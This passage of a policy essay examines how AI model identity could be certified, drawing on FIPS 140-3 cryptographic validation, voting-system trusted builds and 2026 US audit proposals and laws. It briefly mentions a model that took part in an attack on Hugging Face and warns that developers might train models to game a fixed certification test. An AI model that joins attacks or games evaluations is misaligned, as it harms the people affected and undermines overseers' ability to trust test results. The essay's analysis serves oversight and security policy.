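NIST already takes part in a complete system of requirements, testing and certification for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs hashing, signing and encryption. FIPS 140-3, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in 2019, sets their security requirements by adopting an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 24759, sets the test methods. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use validated modules, and NIST treats data protected by an unvalidated module as plaintext.

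The vendor chooses and pays a laboratory, which must be accredited by NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. The module's algorithms are tested first. A NIST server sends the module inputs, and it must return exactly the right outputs. The laboratory then examines the rest of the module and sends a report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Reviewers there question the laboratory and, if satisfied, issue a certificate that normally lasts five years. A public website lists certificates as active, historical or revoked.

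The standard requires a software module to check the integrity of its own code with an approved method before it performs any cryptographic work. Many modules store the key for this check in the software, so anyone who alters the code can calculate a new matching value. The check is therefore better at catching accidental damage than deliberate tampering.

The main complaint about the programme is the wait for a certificate. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used open-source cryptographic library, was released in August 2023. Its module received a FIPS 140-3 certificate about 19 months later, in March 2025, the same month the project's support for the 3.1 series ended. That period includes both the laboratory's work and the government's review. NIST publishes a list of waiting modules, and in 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, valid for two years, to shorten the queue.

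In describing its project to automate the programme, NIST also acknowledges that validation conflicts with the usual advice to install security patches quickly, because a patch can change a module so that its certificate no longer covers it. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a corrected one without a certificate.

A certificate doesn't rule out serious flaws either. In 2017 researchers found that a code library from the chip maker Infineon generated RSA keys that attackers could break with far less computation than intended. Products containing the library had passed FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, even though its tests had exact right answers.

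### How the United States certifies voting systems

For voting systems, the Help America Vote Act of 2002 divides the work between NIST and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC). NIST's director chairs the committee that helps draft the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, and the EAC adopts them. NIST evaluates laboratories and recommends them to the EAC, which decides whether to accredit them. A manufacturer then pays an accredited laboratory to test its system, and the EAC decides whether to certify it. States choose whether to require this certificate, and many do.

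This chain can also be slow. The EAC adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in February 2021 and certified the first system against it in 2025.

The procedure for identifying software is the part most relevant to AI. Before certification, the laboratory compiles the software from source code in a controlled setting, producing what the EAC calls the trusted build. The laboratory records a hash of each file, and the manufacturer must supply a way to show that a machine in the field contains the certified software. An election official can compute the hashes on a delivered machine and compare them with the reference list. NIST's National Software Reference Library, a collection of digests of known software, has also held reference hashes for voting systems.

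Certification is weak protection unless someone compares the software in use with the certified version. In December 2003, an audit for California's secretary of state found that the manufacturer Diebold had installed uncertified software in all 17 counties that used its voting machines. The state required certification, but it learned of the violation only when auditors examined what the counties were running.

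The comparison can also fail. In 2020 an examiner for Texas reported that a hash-checking script from the manufacturer Election Systems & Software could show a match without comparing anything. This is similar to the early fault in Sigstore's command-line tool.

Malicious software on a voting machine could report a false match, as it could on the hospital's servers. The 2005 federal guidelines therefore called for a read-only connection that let officials access the stored software without going through the programs installed on the machine. An assessor at the hospital should likewise read the model files with independent equipment.

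Some files on a voting machine are supposed to change, such as those that describe the candidates in each election. They can't match a reference list made months earlier, so officials have to leave them out of the comparison or check them separately. An attacker would look for a way in through those files. The hospital's system prompt is also supposed to change, so it presents the same problem.

### What carries over to AI

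Much of this system would work for models with little change. A laboratory could use existing tools to compute digests, try to load altered files and examine approval records. NIST already accredits laboratories for similar work. A certificate could list a root digest, which would identify the product more exactly than the name and version on a FIPS certificate. A public list could show which certificates had expired or been revoked.

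Model updates are harder to accommodate. Alder Labs replaced version 1.2 of its model after about five months. At that pace, if a model took as long to certify as OpenSSL's module, three newer versions would be out before the certificate arrived. The hospital's six-month approval would have expired a year earlier.

Models also have many more derived copies than voting software does. FIPS validation deals with a milder form of this problem, because customers often run a module on an operating system the laboratory never tested. The vendor may state that the module still works there, but the programme gives no assurance of it. A model certificate could treat the volunteer's 4-bit copy the same way. It could state that it covers only the listed digests and leave anyone who converts the model to seek a separate certificate.

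The voting procedure depends on a county official being able to open a machine and read its storage. Customers who use a model through an API have no such access to the server. A laboratory could inspect the provider's data centre once, but its report would not cover changes made after the visit. Continuing evidence would have to come from attestation or from re-running a sample of answers.

The trusted build has no practical equivalent for a large model. A laboratory can compile voting software in an afternoon, but it can't repeat months of training on private data and expect to get the same weights. It would have to start from the finished files and rely largely on the developer's account of the files' history.

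The widest gap is in testing behaviour. A hash function has one correct output for each input, so NIST's server can mark a module's outputs right or wrong. No agreed test shows that a model will behave safely with every request it might receive, so two competent laboratories could choose different questions and reach opposite conclusions about the same files.

### Certifying updates

Regulators have several ways to avoid repeating a full assessment after every change. NIST's module programme has shorter routes for changes that don't affect security, for fixes to published vulnerabilities, and for updates that alter less than about 30 per cent of a module's security-relevant features. The EAC lets a laboratory review a very small change and recommend no further testing. Both systems require someone to judge the size of a change, which is difficult when the product is an AI model, because editing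 a single token's weights can matter more than reformatting every file.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers another approach, under a power Congress gave it in 2022. The maker of a medical device with AI can submit a plan that describes the expected changes, how it will test them and what results it will accept. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This suits routine retraining, though it relies on the maker to test honestly and to notice when a change goes beyond the plan.

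An assessor could certify an operator's process for checking model integrity instead of certifying each model. A hospital, for example, would prove once a year that its servers reject models with unapproved digests, and could then adopt a new version on the day its doctors finished testing it. A sound process can still approve a bad model, so the certificate should name the process it covers.

### The federal draft on independent auditors

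Legislators have begun to require or encourage audits of AI developers, but mostly to control catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons. The most detailed scheme is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June. According to FedScoop, its sponsors published it to collect comments before introducing a bill.

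Under the draft, CAISI would license independent verification organisations. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations) would have to hire one of these organisations within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months. The auditor would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and its lead partner would sign the report. CAISI could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a substantial modification. If a change to a model invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it. A developer that broke the audit rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

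This would give AI audits an accreditation step but no common test method. Applicants for a licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two licensed auditors could measure the same developer differently. CAISI would set minimum requirements, but no laboratory could measure the goal itself the way it measures a digest. The draft's criterion is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

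The draft's audit provisions do not require anyone to compare digests. The developer must describe in its published safety framework how it protects nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification, and an auditor could ask for digests as evidence. Unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 15 days of discovering it. A developer that never compares digests might not discover the change, in which case the 15-day reporting period would not begin.

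The draft's definitions also cause problems. It defines an AI model as a set of "parameter values or weights", which leaves out the tokenizer, chat template and system prompt. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as a new feature. A provider that quietly replaced the weights behind an unchanged service could therefore argue that it had made no substantial modification, even though every digest had changed. Adding one sentence that requires the auditor to record the root digest of each model it examined would largely fix this.

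### Illinois

Illinois has gone further than Congress by making audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from developers' own documents about themselves to proof that their processes work. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the late start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

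Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The audit section does not provide for anyone to accredit the auditor, so in practice the developer decides who is competent, although a regulator or court could later disagree.

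The report must assess the developer's "internal controls", but DLA Piper (2026) notes that the Act does not otherwise define the term. One auditor could therefore test whether altered weights fail to load, while another could only read the policy that forbids altering them.

As in the federal draft, the audit covers the developer's practices for protecting unreleased weights, so it does not cover an altered copy of an open-weight model on a public hub. Illinois also defines incidents more narrowly, counting unauthorised modification of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that caught an intruder's change before it hurt anyone would not have to report it on that ground.

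The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, with its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report need not include a digest. Large developers must provide their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims", and a digest would fit naturally beside them. Without one, a reader can't tell which files the claims describe.

The hospital would gain little from either scheme. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per parameter for each token of training text. If Alder Labs had trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold.

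### California and the White House accord

California chose a voluntary scheme, in which no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set rules for designating IVOs. The law takes effect a year before that deadline, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. The agency must also state that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any model.

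Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the bill creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry would help a hospital find an auditor, but it would not identify models.

SB 813 began as something closer to certification. Under past versions summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. A developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. A later version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, replaced this with two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for advanced safety. Legislators dropped those too. Under the final law, an audit is relevant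 evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company could include digest checks in its internal controls, but the reported commitments do not require them.

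| Scheme | Status | Who must have an audit | Who approves the auditor | What it covers on model identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | CAISI | Protection of nonpublic weights; no digest required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | The largest frontier developers, every year | The audit section names nobody | Protection of unreleased weights; no digest in the audit or model report |
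| California SB 813 | Enacted; rules due by January 2028 | Nobody | A state agency | Nothing specific |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | Depends on other laws | A state registry lists auditors | A registry of auditors, not models |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Companies that choose to keep their commitment | Not reported | Not among the reported commitments |

### Who pays the auditor

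Every scheme that sets rules on payment allows the developer to pay its auditor. Vendors of cryptographic modules and voting machines also pay the laboratories that test their products. This arrangement can work if the auditor has more to lose from a false report than from an unhappy client. Illinois and California both ban payments that depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that a lenient report will win it next year's contract.

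Free help from the developer can create a less obvious dependence. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The investigators also used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong. But few independent groups could have paid that much themselves, and a developer that supplies the money and the tools could limit an inquiry by withdrawing them.

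Checking a model's identity needs far less help. An auditor can hash 140 GB on an ordinary computer using software the developer did not write.

The federal draft would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept work where one mistake could bring a claim for billions of dollars. But the immunity would also remove one of an auditor's main reasons to be careful. CAISI could revoke a careless auditor's licence, but that would not compensate victims.

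### Should certification be compulsory?

One argument for compulsory certification is that careful developers will pay for a voluntary audit they expect to pass, while careless ones will avoid it. Customers can't solve this by inspecting developers themselves. A hospital sees only a model's files or its answers, so it can't tell whether an insider could have swapped the weights before release.

Opponents can reply that buyers don't need a law, because they can refuse to buy a model without a certificate. A federal agency or a large bank can do this, but a small hospital has little bargaining power over a developer with millions of other customers. A few large buyers could still benefit everyone, because a developer that signs its models for one agency can distribute the same signatures to all its customers.

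The most serious objection to a compulsory certificate is that it may imply more than anyone can test. Patients and courts would tend to read "certified" as "safe", although no agreed test can show that a model is safe. Even in cryptography, where tests are much better, the flaw in Infineon's library went unnoticed. A law could also make a poor test hard to replace, and developers would then train their models to pass it.

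This objection is strong against certificates of safe behaviour but much weaker against the three requirements in the table at the start, because an assessor can test whether an altered file loads. A narrow certificate could still mislead someone who saw only the word "certified", so its title should include what the assessor checked, for example "verified model identity".

Certification could also cause delays. If a developer had to wait 19 months before shipping a repaired chat template, the requirement would keep dangerous versions in use. Certifying the process would mostly solve this, as would letting urgent fixes run provisionally. Neither would help if the country had too few assessors, which is a reason to start with a small group of operators.

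The debate in Congress has been broader. Cybersecurity Dive reports that some Republicans said the federal draft could undermine innovation, while civil society groups, safety advocates, labour groups and some Democrats objected to its limits on state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate models after deployment. Illinois's audit covers both stages, so a court might have to decide how much of it the state could still enforce. Illinois doesn't require a digest, so if Congress replaced the state's audit with one that didn't record a digest either, the change would not make a model's identity harder to verify.

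A sensible first rule would apply to operators whose mistakes could injure people or cost them their savings, such as hospitals and banks. They would have to record each model file's digest, check who signed it and refuse unapproved files. Most could declare their own compliance, subject to unannounced inspections of a random sample and a penalty for false statements. Volunteers who convert models would have no new duty, but a hospital could use their copies only after approving the files itself. Certificates of safe behaviour should stay voluntary until laboratories reliably get the same results when they test the same model.
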